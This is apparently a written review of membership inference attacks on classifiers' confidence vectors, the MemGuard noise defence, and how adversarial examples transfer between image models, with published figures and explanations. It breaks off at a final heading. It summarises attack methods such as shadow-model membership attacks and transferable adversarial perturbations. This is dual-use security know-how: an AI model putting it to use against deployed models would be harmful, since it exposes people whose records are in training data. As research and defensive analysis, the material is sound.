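# Transfer of adversarial examples between models, and whether it can protect confidence vectors from membership inference

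## Confidence vectors, membership inference and adversarial examples

A membership inference attack uses a machine-learning model's outputs to guess whether a given record was in its training data. Attackers usually train a second classifier to do the guessing. A small, deliberate change to an input can make a classifier give a wrong answer, and the same change often works on other classifiers too. Jia, Salem and colleagues (2019) expected that a model's owner could use this weakness to mislead an attacker's classifier without ever seeing it. Their defence, *MemGuard*, adds noise to the model's outputs before releasing them.

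### What the target classifier returns

The target classifier is the deployed model whose training data the owner wants to protect. For each input it returns a confidence vector, a list of probabilities with one entry per class, which together sum to 1. The class with the largest entry is the predicted label. In a neural network the vector comes from the softmax function, which turns the raw scores of the last layer (the logits, written *z*) into probabilities:

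$$s_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a classifier sorts medical scans into healthy, benign and malignant, and computes logits of 2, 1 and 0 for one scan. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, their total is 11.11, and the confidence vector is (0.665, 0.245, 0.090). For a second scan, with logits of 6, 1 and 0, the vector is (0.991, 0.007, 0.002). Both scans get the label "healthy", so only someone who sees the scores can tell them apart. Most membership inference attacks use differences of this kind.

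### Why training records stand out

A member is a record in the target classifier's training set, and a non-member is any other record. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce its average error on members, which in practice means pushing the probability of the correct class towards 1 for each of them. Some of what the model learns is general and raises this probability for new records too. The rest is specific to single records and raises it only for them. An overfitted model has learned a lot of this specific detail, so it returns lopsided vectors like (0.991, 0.007, 0.002) more often for members than for non-members. The usual measure of overfitting is the train-test gap, the model's accuracy on its training data minus its accuracy on new data.

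Revealing that someone's record was in a training set is harmful when everyone in the set shares a sensitive fact, though it is mostly harmless for a public collection of photographs. Salem, Zhang and colleagues (2018) give the standard example in *ML-Leaks*: if a model was trained on people with a certain disease, an attacker who learns that a victim's record is a member also learns the victim's health status. Song and Mittal (2020) give a milder example in *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, where membership in a hospital's training set shows that a person was once a patient there. However, Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) argue in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* that an inference threatens privacy only if it is close to certain, and that most published attacks fall short of this under realistic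 conditions. Their objection is weakest for the single-disease model, where being a member means having the disease, but even there an uncertain inference reveals little.

Researchers normally test an attack on equal numbers of members and non-members. Attack accuracy is the share of these records that the attack classifies correctly, so random guessing scores 50%. The true positive rate is the share of members that the attack labels as members, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members that it labels as members. On a balanced set, accuracy is the average of the true positive rate and one minus the false positive rate. Early papers often report precision and recall instead of accuracy. Precision is the share of records labelled as members that are members, and random guessing also scores 50% on a balanced set. Recall is another name for the true positive rate.

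These measures can give quite different impressions of the same attack. Against a model trained on location records, the first attack of this kind reached a precision of 0.678 and a recall of 0.98. Jebreel and colleagues calculate from these figures that its false positive rate was 46.5%, which puts its accuracy at about 76%. An attack can therefore perform well above chance and still label nearly half of all non-members as members. Later work, including the likelihood ratio attack LiRA, focuses more on how well an attack performs when false positives are very rare.

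Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) introduced that first attack in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*. They ran it against models that Google's prediction service had trained on several datasets. The table sorts their results by train-test gap.

| Training data (number of classes) | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Train-test gap | Attack precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
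| Census income (2) | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.006 | 0.503 |
| Purchases (2) | 0.999 | 0.984 | 0.015 | 0.505 |
| Handwritten digits (10) | 0.984 | 0.928 | 0.056 | 0.517 |
| Purchases (10) | 0.999 | 0.866 | 0.133 | 0.550 |
| Hospital stays (100) | 0.668 | 0.517 | 0.151 | 0.657 |
| Purchases (20) | 1.000 | 0.781 | 0.219 | 0.590 |
| Purchases (50) | 1.000 | 0.693 | 0.307 | 0.860 |
| Locations (30) | 1.000 | 0.673 | 0.327 | 0.678 |
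| Purchases (100) | 0.999 | 0.659 | 0.340 | 0.935 |

The trend is clearest in the five purchase rows, which all draw on the same shopping histories. These rows do not isolate overfitting, because the number of classes rises along with the gap, and more classes give the attacker a longer confidence vector with more information in it. Salem and colleagues isolated overfitting better by keeping the dataset fixed and varying only the number of passes over the training data, from 10 to 100. Their attack improved as the passes increased. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) also supports the link between overfitting and membership inference, with both formal analysis and experiments.

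Overfitting does not fully explain how much a model leaks. The location model has a slightly larger gap than the 50-class purchase model but leaks far less. On the 100-class purchase data, one Amazon model had a larger gap than the Google model (about 50 points versus about 34), yet the attack's median precision was lower against the Amazon model (0.84 versus 0.94). Shokri and colleagues concluded that the type and structure of a model matter too.

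Jebreel and colleagues examined 61 combinations of attack and dataset from the best-known papers and could work out the train-test gap for 37 of them. The gap exceeded ten points in 27 of those, so most of the results they could check come from overfitted models that their owners had reason to improve anyway. However, some individual records remain exposed even in models that generalise well.

### The shadow-model attack

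An attacker who wants to train a classifier to distinguish members from non-members needs labelled examples. The target classifier returns confidence vectors, but the attacker doesn't know which of them belong to members. Shokri and colleagues got round this by building imitations of the target, which they called shadow models. The attacker trains the shadow models, and so knows which records were used to train each one.

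1. The attacker collects data that resembles the target's training data. Real records from the same population work best, but the attacker can also generate records from population statistics, or start from random records and keep altering them until the target classifier assigns them high confidence.
2. The attacker trains a number of shadow models on this data, with the same algorithm as the target or through the same commercial service. Shokri and colleagues used 20 for the purchase data and 100 for small colour images.
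3. The attacker queries each shadow model with its own training records and labels the resulting confidence vectors "in". An equal number of records from outside that shadow model's training set supplies the vectors with the label "out".
4. On these labelled vectors the attacker trains the attack classifier, which outputs member or non-member. Shokri and colleagues trained a separate small network for each true class, because confidence vectors look different from class to class.
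5. The attacker sends the record of interest to the target classifier and passes the returned vector to the attack classifier for that record's class.

The method assumes that models trained in similar ways on similar data behave alike, so that a rule learned on the imitations also works on the target. The experiments support this, and the imitations need not be very good. Against the Google model for the 100-class purchase data, overall precision was 0.935 with real shadow data, 0.896 with records synthesised by querying the target, and 0.795 with records generated from simple statistics. The synthesised records took an average of 156 queries each, and recall with them fell to 0.526. Replacing 10% of the features in the location data with random values barely changed precision, which went from 0.678 to 0.666.

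Salem and colleagues then showed that a much simpler attack works about as well. They trained one shadow model and one attack classifier, and gave the classifier only the three largest scores in the confidence vector, sorted from high to low, which discards the information about which class each score belongs to. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images in 100 classes, this attack reached a precision and recall of 0.95. The original method, with 10 shadow models and 100 attack classifiers, reached a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.94.

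Sorting also removes the class names, so vectors from unrelated tasks become comparable and the shadow model no longer has to imitate the target. Salem and colleagues trained a shadow model on newsgroup posts and used it to attack an image classifier trained on CIFAR-100, with a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.93. When they plotted the top three scores for these two datasets, members of both clustered together on the same side of a shared boundary. For other pairs, such as handwritten digits and 10-class purchases, they found no such clusters and the attack did not transfer.

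An attack classifier can be as simple as a single threshold, which labels a record a member if the model's confidence in the correct class is high enough. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* reports that a simple threshold attack comes surprisingly close to the accuracy of the shadow-model attack, and *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019) uses confidence thresholds for most of its experiments. A model owner who wants to mislead the attacker's classifier may therefore face either a neural network or a simple threshold.

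All these attackers have black-box access, which means they can send records to the target classifier and read the confidence vectors but cannot look at its parameters. Usually they also know the record's true label, have data from a similar distribution, and know either the target's architecture or the service that trained it. The work of Salem and colleagues suggests that few of these extras are essential. Using a shadow model with half the target's training parameters weakened the attack very little on the purchase data, and an attack that applies a threshold to the largest score needs neither a shadow model nor the true label. The confidence vector is harder to do without, although some attacks use only predicted labels.

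### Adversarial examples and transfer

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. The term comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013). Their paper, *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that changes too small to see could make an image classifier mislabel pictures it had classified correctly. The direction of the change matters far more than its size. In their tests on handwritten digits, crafted changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced the targeted network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right.

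A linear classifier is enough to show how this can happen. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, consider a model that multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds up the results. Move every feature by a tiny amount ε, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative:

$$w^\top(x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)) = w^\top x + \varepsilon m n$$

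Here *n* is the number of features and *m* is the average size of a weight. With 1,000 features and an average weight of 0.1, a change of only 0.01 per feature moves the output by 1. These changes all add up, whereas random changes would mostly cancel out.

Transfer occurs when an adversarial example made on one model, the source model, also fools another, the receiving model. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) defines this formally. A change δ is computed to make the source model *f* give *x* + δ a different label from *x*. The example transfers to a receiving model *f′* if *f′*(*x* + δ) ≠ *f′*(*x*), and the number of inputs for which this holds measures transfer between the two models. Szegedy and colleagues had already observed transfer between networks with different numbers of layers and, more surprisingly, between networks trained on separate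 halves of a dataset.

The literature also distinguishes targeted attacks, which are meant to produce one particular wrong answer, from non-targeted attacks, which are meant to produce any wrong answer (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*). The two are equivalent against the attack classifier used for membership inference, because it has only two possible answers and only one of them can be wrong.

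### From attacking a hidden model to defending against one

Transfer first drew attention as a danger. An attacker who cannot see inside a commercial classifier can train a substitute, craft adversarial examples on the substitute, and send them to the commercial classifier. Papernot and colleagues did this to classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, using 800 queries to train the substitute. Amazon's classifier misclassified 96.19% of the crafted inputs, and Google's misclassified 88.94%.

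In the defence that Jia and colleagues proposed, the model owner, rather than the attacker, crafts the adversarial example, by changing the confidence vector before it is released. The owner trains their own membership classifier, the defence classifier, to serve as the source model. The receiving model is the spy's attack classifier. This defence does not alter how the target classifier is trained. Differential privacy does, and it guarantees that training is almost equally likely to produce any given model whether or not a particular record is in the data.

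A model owner who crafts adversarial examples to fool an attack classifier has a harder job, in one important respect, than Papernot and colleagues had. They could query the hidden models and fit their substitute to the outputs. The owner cannot query the attack classifier, which runs on someone else's computer and may not exist until after the owner has chosen a defence. Jia and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the defence but the defender does not know the attack classifier.

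The inputs also differ. Each digit image in the experiments of Szegedy and colleagues has 784 pixels, while a confidence vector for three classes has three entries, so tiny changes to each entry add up to much less. However, the noise added to a confidence vector can be visible to a human, as long as the result is a valid list of probabilities with the same predicted label and the distortion is within what the owner will tolerate. This can leave room for sizeable changes to each score.

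Salem and colleagues found that newsgroup posts and images share a boundary between members and non-members, which gives the owner some hope of protecting confidence vectors with noise. If most attack classifiers use roughly the same boundary, noise that moves a vector across it for one classifier should do so for many. But an attacker who knows about the noise can train on noisy vectors and may well learn a different boundary.

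## How often adversarial examples transfer, and between which models

Published transfer rates range from below 1% to nearly 100%. This spread comes partly from differences between the models and partly from the attack method, the size of the change to the input, and how researchers count successes.

### How researchers compute a transfer rate

A transfer rate is usually the share of the source model's adversarial examples that the receiving model gets wrong. For a receiving model *f′* and *N* inputs *x* with correct labels *y* and crafted changes δ,

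$$\text{transfer rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[f'(x_i+\delta_i)\neq y_i\right]$$

where the bracketed term counts 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Some papers report the receiving model's accuracy on the altered inputs instead, so a low figure there means strong transfer.

The formula also counts errors that the receiving model would have made anyway. Suppose a model classifies 70 of 100 images correctly before the change, and 35 of those 70 after it. The formula gives a transfer rate of 65%, although the change caused errors on only half of the images the model had classified correctly. Careful studies avoid this by using only images that the receiving model classifies correctly beforehand.

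Discarding examples that failed to fool the source model also raises the transfer rate. If half of the examples fail on the source and those rarely fool other models, discarding them nearly doubles the rate. The filtered rate is a fair measure of how often successful attacks transfer, but it overstates how often an attempted attack fools the target model.

### Early measurements on handwritten digits

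Szegedy and colleagues crafted examples on each of six digit classifiers and tested them on the other five. The examples fooled the other classifiers between 2% and 87.1% of the time. The highest rate was between two linear classifiers that differed only in how strongly training had penalised large weights. The rate also depended on which model the examples came from. Those from a network with two layers of 200 units fooled one with two layers of 100 units 20.3% of the time, compared with 6.6% in the other direction.

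Some of the reported rates show very little transfer. One linear classifier misclassified 22.7% of the adversarial examples made for another, but it already misclassified 21.2% of the unmodified training images, and strong random noise also produced an error rate of 22.7%. The 20.3% rate between the two networks is much better evidence of transfer, because random noise larger than the crafted changes caused no errors in the receiving network.

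Papernot and colleagues then compared five techniques on the same kind of digits: neural networks, logistic regression (a linear classifier with a softmax output), support vector machines (which place a boundary as far as possible from the classes on either side), decision trees (chains of yes-or-no tests on single pixels) and nearest neighbours (which copies the label of the most similar training image).

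The first experiment measured transfer between models that used the same technique, with five models per technique, each trained on a separate set of 10,000 images. More than 94% of examples transferred between logistic regression models, and at least 49% between neural networks. Examples transferred less often between models that used the other three techniques.

The test of transfer between techniques used one model of each kind, trained on all 50,000 training images. The support vector machine misclassified 91.43% of the examples made against logistic regression, the highest rate between two different techniques. The decision tree misclassified 87.42% of the same examples. The neural network was the hardest to fool, misclassifying between 0.82% and 38.27% of examples depending on which model they were made against. A majority vote of all five models gave only partial protection, misclassifying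 44.14% of the logistic regression examples.

These rates are not all comparable. Changes crafted on the decision tree averaged 1.05% in size, compared with 11.5% for those crafted on the neural network, logistic regression and the support vector machine, so the tree's examples were less likely to fool other models.

No source model's examples transferred best to every receiving model. Logistic regression produced more transferable examples than the neural network, except when the receiving model was a neural network. *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* (2018) reports a similar asymmetry from 50 neural networks and 50 support vector machines. Examples made on the networks fooled the support vector machines much more often than random changes did, but examples made on the support vector machines fooled the networks only slightly more often than random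 changes did.

### Causing any error or a chosen one

In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested transfer between five networks using 100 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes. All five networks classified the original photographs correctly, so any later error came from the adversarial change. When any wrong label counted as a success, between 61% and 95% of the examples transferred, depending on the pair of networks, with an average of about 80%.

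Transfer was far harder when the attack aimed for a specific wrong label. The source model gave that label every time, but the other models gave it in only 0 to 4% of cases, and larger changes to the inputs did not raise that rate.

To see why, Liu and colleagues altered one photograph along two directions and plotted the label each of five models gave at every point. The region where the label stayed correct had a similar outline for all five, so a change that makes one model mislabel the image tends to make the others mislabel it too. Further out, the wrong labels differed between models. No model gave more than 21 of the 1,000 possible labels anywhere in its plot, so an attacker moving in those directions could not produce most target labels, even on the source model.

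Adversarial examples transferred much more often when they were crafted on several models at once. Liu and colleagues averaged the outputs of four networks, searched for a change to the input that made this average favour a label they had chosen, and tested the result on a fifth network. The fifth network gave the chosen label in 11% to 46% of cases. When any wrong label counted as a success, at least 94% of examples transferred, even though the changes were smaller than those crafted on one model. They reasoned that a change that fools four different models is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of one.

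The researchers also sent examples aimed at a chosen label to Clarifai, a commercial image classifier whose design and training data they did not know. Of the examples crafted on one network, 57% led Clarifai to give irrelevant labels, but only 2% produced something close to the chosen label. Crafting on four networks raised these figures to 76% and 18%. They judged the labels by eye because Clarifai's label set differed from ImageNet's.

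### Ordinary image models in 2026

Attack methods have improved greatly since then. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) compared dozens of them under common conditions in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*. They made most of the examples on one network, ResNet-50, from 1,000 images. No colour value could change by more than 16 on a scale from 0 to 255 (a cap of 16/255).

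A basic method, I-FGSM, changes an image in ten small steps, each in a direction that increases the source model's error. It fooled the source model, ResNet-50, on 99.6% of images, but it fooled the seven other ordinary models on an average of 19.6%. The best method, OPS, averaged 96.5% on those seven. OPS applies random transformations and perturbations while it computes the change to the image, which makes the result depend less on the details of the source model.

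An attack that fools its source model more often can transfer less well. FGSM, the one-step predecessor of I-FGSM, fooled the source model, ResNet-50, on only 49.2% of images, but its average success rate on the other seven models was 28.5%, well above I-FGSM's. I-FGSM's extra steps had mostly fitted the changes in the images to ResNet-50.

The benchmark also confirms that adversarial examples transfer more often when they are crafted on several models. Examples crafted with a standard attack on ResNet-50 alone fooled four transformer models, which process images quite differently, 22.8% of the time on average. Crafting them on four convolutional networks, including ResNet-50, raised this to 54.4%.

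Chosen labels now also transfer well under these conditions. One method, which used 300 steps and a learned combination of image transformations, made the seven other models give the chosen label 77.6% of the time on average. Liu and colleagues found rates of 0 to 4% largely because the methods they had were weaker.

However, these high rates depend heavily on the cap. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) repeated several attacks with a cap of 4/255. They also crafted the adversarial examples on ResNet-50, tested them on three other ordinary models, and used 500 images that every model in the comparison classified correctly. The PGD attack in the table is closely related to I-FGSM.

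| Goal and cap | PGD, average success | OPS, average success |
|---|---|---|
| Any error, 16/255 | 6.2% | 71.9% |
| Any error, 4/255 | 2.8% | 14.3% |
| Chosen label, 16/255 | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Chosen label, 4/255 | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The size of the cap explains most of the apparent conflict between the two papers. OPS was the strongest method in both, and its average fell from 71.9% to 14.3% when the cap shrank from 16/255 to 4/255. The remaining difference at 16/255 (96.5% against 71.9%) probably reflects the different receiving models and the stricter choice of images. Liu and colleagues made even larger changes, with a typical size of about 23 on the same 0 to 255 scale, which is more than a cap of 16 permits.

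Wang, Zheng and colleagues argue that large changes inflate transfer because they damage the image for any model, whether or not the models share a weakness. This can only be part of the explanation, because PGD reached just 6.2% with the same cap of 16/255. Either the direction of the change matters a lot, or OPS damages the image more within the same cap. In both cases, a large cap helps someone who only needs the receiving model to make a mistake.

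### Models trained to resist adversarial examples

Adversarial training crafts adversarial examples throughout training and teaches the model to classify them correctly. The resulting models, usually called robust, withstand direct attacks better but tend to lose some accuracy on ordinary images. Adversarial examples crafted on them also transfer unusually well to other models.

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, trained robust versions of 36 architectures. They tested transfer from four small architectures to eight larger ones, using an ordinary and a robust version of each. They used 2,000 images and an attack designed for transfer, with perturbations capped at 16/255. The table adds the receiving models' average accuracy on untouched images and the share of that accuracy the attack removed, both calculated from the paper's results for individual models.

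| Source | Receiving models | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | Robust | 64.3% | 13.2% | 80% |
| Robust | Ordinary | 78.3% | 26.6% | 66% |
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 78.3% | 32.9% | 58% |
| Ordinary | Robust | 64.3% | 48.1% | 25% |

Adversarial examples made on robust models reduced accuracy more than those made on ordinary models, whichever kind of model received them. They lowered accuracy by about the same amount in both groups, 51 percentage points for robust models and 52 for ordinary ones. The source mattered most for robust models, which lost only 16 points to examples from ordinary models. Awad and colleagues emphasise the lowest accuracy in the table, 13.2%, as a sign that robust models are especially vulnerable to one another's examples, but this is less clear than it looks because robust models started with lower accuracy.

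Wang, Zheng and colleagues also found that adversarial examples made on robust models transfer well. With perturbations capped at 16/255, plain PGD on a robust model fooled four ordinary models 78.5% of the time on average, compared with 6.2% for PGD on an ordinary ResNet-50.

Between robust models, however, transfer success rates are much smaller than the losses that Awad and colleagues measured. With perturbations capped at 4/255, PGD examples from one robust classifier fooled another in 1.4% to 13.6% of cases, and 5.8% on average. Wang, Zheng and colleagues still describe transfer within the robust family as strong, because they compare it with the success rate of a direct attack. For example, examples from a robust Swin-B fooled a robust ViT-B 13.6% of the time, about a third of the 42.0% success rate of a direct attack on ViT-B.

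The size of the change again explains much of the gap between the two papers. Awad and colleagues trained their robust models against changes of at most 2/255, then attacked them with changes up to eight times as large. They also used a stronger transfer method and counted images that the receiving model already misclassified before the attack.

Adversarial examples rarely transferred between a robust model and an ordinary one, even when both had the same architecture. With perturbations capped at 4/255, PGD examples from an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled a robust ResNet-50 0.4% of the time, and those from the robust model fooled the ordinary one 5.6% of the time. The pattern was similar for image encoders in a system that answers questions about pictures: examples transferred between robust encoders 6.0% to 11.8% of the time, but those from an ordinary encoder fooled systems with robust encoders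 at most 0.6% of the time.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues report a much higher average, 80.4%, for purifiers, which clean an image before it reaches a classifier. All the systems in that experiment used the same classifier after the purifier, so the figure shows that an adversarial change can survive different kinds of cleaning, but it is weak evidence about transfer between separately trained classifiers.

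### What source and receiving model need to share

In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) separated the influence of architecture from that of training. They trained 60 detectors to tell real face images from manipulated ones, one for each combination of six network architectures (backbones), two kinds of pretraining and five sets of deepfakes. In pretraining, the networks had first learned a different task, either recognising faces or classifying ImageNet photographs. The 60 detectors gave 3,540 ordered pairs of source and receiving model.

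Two attacks, AutoAttack and CW-EOT, altered 2,000 manipulated images by at most 8/255 to make a detector classify them as authentic. AutoAttack combines several standard methods. CW-EOT looks for a change that still works after small rotations, shifts, rescaling and noise, and tries to push the image past the decision threshold by a margin. Both fooled the source detector almost every time. On other detectors, AutoAttack succeeded on average in 7.21% of cases and CW-EOT in 19.52%, counting only images that the receiving detector had classified correctly.

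The next table shows how many percentage points higher the success rate was when the two detectors shared a property, with their other measured properties held fixed.

| Shared property | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact backbone | 22.34 | 13.48 |
| Pretraining | 9.39 | 21.25 |
| Deepfake training data | 3.19 | 19.03 |
| Broad architecture family | 3.73 | 7.12 |

All four properties helped under both attacks, but the exact backbone mattered most for AutoAttack, while pretraining and training data mattered more for CW-EOT. A source that suits one attack may therefore be a poor choice for another. Mamede and colleagues trained each combination only once, so they could not measure how much the rates vary between training runs of the same detector.

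Like a membership attack classifier, these detectors have only two possible answers, so any error gives the answer the attacker wants. Even so, examples may transfer to them less readily than Liu and colleagues' untargeted examples did, as the averages of 7.21% and 19.52% show.

A model with a low average transfer rate can still be vulnerable to an attacker who has many sources to choose from. Mamede and colleagues calculated how often at least one of many sources, with either attack, would fool a given detector. This rate averaged 96.37% with all sources included, and 64.48% after they excluded sources with the same backbone as the detector and sources trained on all of its deepfake data. Both figures are upper limits, because to reach them a real attacker would have to know which source works for each image.

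### Predicting transfer to an untested model

A published transfer rate is an average over the pairs of models the researchers chose to test, and the rate for a single pair can be far from that average. When Awad and colleagues transferred adversarial examples between ordinary models, the receiving models kept 32.9% accuracy on average, but 5.35% for one pair and 60.35% for two others. Testing more images would make each of these numbers more precise, but it would reveal little about models outside the experiment.

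Adversarial examples are likely to transfer better than average if the receiving model shares the source model's pretraining, training data or backbone. Crafting them on a varied set of models and allowing larger changes to the input also make transfer more likely. None of these factors guarantees a minimum transfer rate for a new model, and in several of these experiments some pairs of models had almost no transfer.

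An average transfer rate is also a poor forecast when an opponent chooses the receiving model. Mamede and colleagues let the side crafting the examples pick the best of many source models, but an attacker facing MemGuard can train several attack classifiers and keep the one that the noise misleads least. The lowest transfer rate the attacker can find is then the one that matters to the model's owner.

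## Competing explanations of why adversarial examples transfer

A model owner needs to know why adversarial examples transfer in order to predict how noise will affect an unseen attack classifier. Under the main explanations, adversarial examples transfer only between models that respond to the same changes in the input, but the explanations differ on why separately trained models do so.

### The linear case

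Suppose the receiving model computes a score *g*(*x*) = *w*ᵀ*x* + *b* and gives the correct label whenever the score is positive. The gradient is the direction in which the score rises fastest. For a linear model it is simply the weight vector *w*, wherever the input lies. The source model is also linear, with weights *v*. An attacker who can see only the source moves the input a distance ε in the direction opposite to *v*, which lowers the source's score as fast as possible. The receiving model's score then falls by

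$$g(x) - g\!\left(x - \varepsilon\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}\right) = \varepsilon\,\lVert w\rVert\cos\theta$$

where ‖*w*‖ is the length (norm) of the receiving model's gradient and θ is the angle between the two gradients. The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. When it is negative, the attack backfires and raises the receiving model's score.

If a point is 0.5 from the receiving model's boundary, an attacker who follows that model's own gradient needs a step of 0.5. An attacker who follows a source gradient that has a cosine of 0.3 with the receiving model's gradient needs a step of 0.5 / 0.3, or about 1.67. A random direction in a 784-pixel image typically has a cosine of about 0.036, and half the time its sign is wrong. Even with the right sign, the step would have to be about 14 long. Modest alignment is therefore enough for transfer if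 the attacker is allowed a change a few times larger than a direct attack needs. This is one reason transfer rates depend heavily on the cap on the size of the change.

Neural networks are not linear, but *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) derives the same relation for them by treating the loss (a measure of how wrong a model's answer is) as roughly linear near the input. The approximation works for small changes to the input, and for larger ones if the model curves little. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years*, a survey by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), reports that some researchers doubt the linear account holds for large changes.

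### Gradient alignment and simple source models

In the formula, the length of the receiving model's gradient reflects how vulnerable that model is to any attack, and the cosine gives the share of a direct attack's effect that remains when the attacker uses a different model. Demontis and colleagues added a third factor, the variability of the source's loss, which is how much that loss changes at a given point after retraining on a fresh sample of the same data. If the loss changes a lot, an example that fools the source probably exploits a quirk of one training set.

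They tested these ideas on images of handwritten eights and nines. The source and receiving models were trained on separate sets of 5,900 images each, and the attacker never queried the receiving model. For each of several techniques, including logistic regression, support vector machines and neural networks, they trained a complex model and a simpler one. The simpler models had smaller gradients and resisted direct attacks better. Adversarial examples made on the simpler models also transferred better on average, even when the source models were trained on only 20% of their data. The more closely two models' gradients aligned, the closer a transferred attack came to doing as much damage as a direct one. Tests on Android malware gave mostly similar results.

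Gradient length is a fair guide to vulnerability only when the models use the same technique. The complex logistic regression had the longest gradients in the digit experiment but was not the most vulnerable model. Random forests, which take a vote among many decision trees, are a bigger problem for the theory because they have no useful gradient, yet examples made on most other models still fooled them with small changes. One tree tested whether a pixel was brighter than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attack changed the result by raising that pixel from 0 to 0.028. Forests were much harder to fool on the malware data, where the attack altered only a few features and so was unlikely to affect every tree. Gradient alignment therefore predicts transfer well for smooth models, but some transfer has other causes.

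### Shared directions and nearby boundaries

A gradient gives one best direction, but a step at an angle to it can also succeed if the cap on step size is large enough. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) counted how many such directions two models share. They proved that if a step needs only a fraction α of the best direction's effect, up to 1/α² mutually perpendicular directions will work, provided the input has at least that many dimensions. With α = 0.2, that is up to 25 directions.

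On digit images, with changes of length 5, an average of 44 such directions fooled one fully connected network, and about 25 of these also fooled a deeper one. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the source 99% of the time and the receiving network 89%, so the shared weakness was a continuous region rather than isolated points. But the often-quoted figure of 25 depends on the type of network. Two convolutional networks, the usual design for images, shared only about two directions out of 15, although random mixtures still fooled the receiving network 63% of the time.

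Tramèr and colleagues also measured how far apart the decision boundaries of different models are. In the adversarial direction, the average distance from a digit to the source network's boundary was 1.64, and the second network's boundary was another 0.32 away. An attack that goes slightly past one boundary will therefore usually cross the other. Adversarial training of the second network widened the gap to 0.63, but the total distance of 2.27 was well below the permitted perturbation of 5. The boundaries were also close together in random directions and in directions towards real images of another class.

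Nearby boundaries explain how an example can fool two models, but not why the boundaries are close. One early suggestion was that separately trained models end up with similar weights. Zhang and colleagues report that later work found no such similarity between models trained on ImageNet, so the suggestion may be true only for small datasets.

A better explanation comes from the data. Tramèr and colleagues computed the average images of a 3 and a 7, then shifted each 3 towards the average 7 and vice versa, which requires no source model. They studied classifiers that compute features from an image and then apply linear weights to them, as most neural networks do. They proved that the shift fools such a classifier on some images under two main conditions. The weights must point sufficiently along the difference between the classes' average features, and a shift in the image must produce a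 similar shift in the features.

| Model | Accuracy on original digits | Accuracy on shifted digits |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

All the models met both conditions except the convolutional network, which did not preserve the direction of the shift well enough but still misclassified 24% of the shifted digits. Linear and quadratic models whose weights did not point along the difference in averages were inaccurate on this task, so any two accurate models of these kinds share a weakness. The theorem guarantees only that the shift will fool the model on some inputs, and it does not give a transfer rate.

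### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, extended the idea that the data cause transfer. They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an input into a number. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label *y*, and robust if it stays useful under the worst change δ that the attacker is allowed to make:

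$$\mathbb{E}\left[y\,f(x)\right]\ge\rho \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\right]\ge\gamma$$

with ρ and γ both above zero. The shape of a dog's ears might be a robust feature. A faint pattern in the pixels might predict "dog" just as well in ordinary photographs but disappear or reverse under a tiny change. Ordinary training rewards both kinds of feature equally, since it aims only for accuracy. Models trained on similar data should therefore pick up similar fragile features, and a change that reverses those features should fool all of them.

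The main evidence is an experiment with mislabelled images. The researchers slightly altered each training image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, so that an ordinary network assigned it to a different class. They then labelled each altered image with that wrong class, so a picture that clearly showed a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered images with correct labels.

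With wrong classes chosen at random, the new network reached 63.3% accuracy, compared with 95.3% for ordinary training and 10% for guessing. In a stricter version, each class always received the same wrong label, so a network that learned from the visible content would give wrong answers on the test. The new network still reached 43.7%, so the small adversarial changes must have contained real information about the classes.

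Goh (2019) pointed out in *Robust Feature Leakage* that the altered images might also contain faint traces of robust features. Goh calculated that these could account for at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in one version with random labels. This weakens the random-label result but leaves much of the accuracy unexplained. The stricter version is less open to the objection because its images' visible content indicated the wrong class.

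Ilyas and colleagues also tested the link to transfer. They trained five network designs on the mislabelled images, which they had crafted on a ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from those images were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples when trained normally. The explanation predicts this pattern, though five designs are a small sample.

### Adversarial examples that do not transfer

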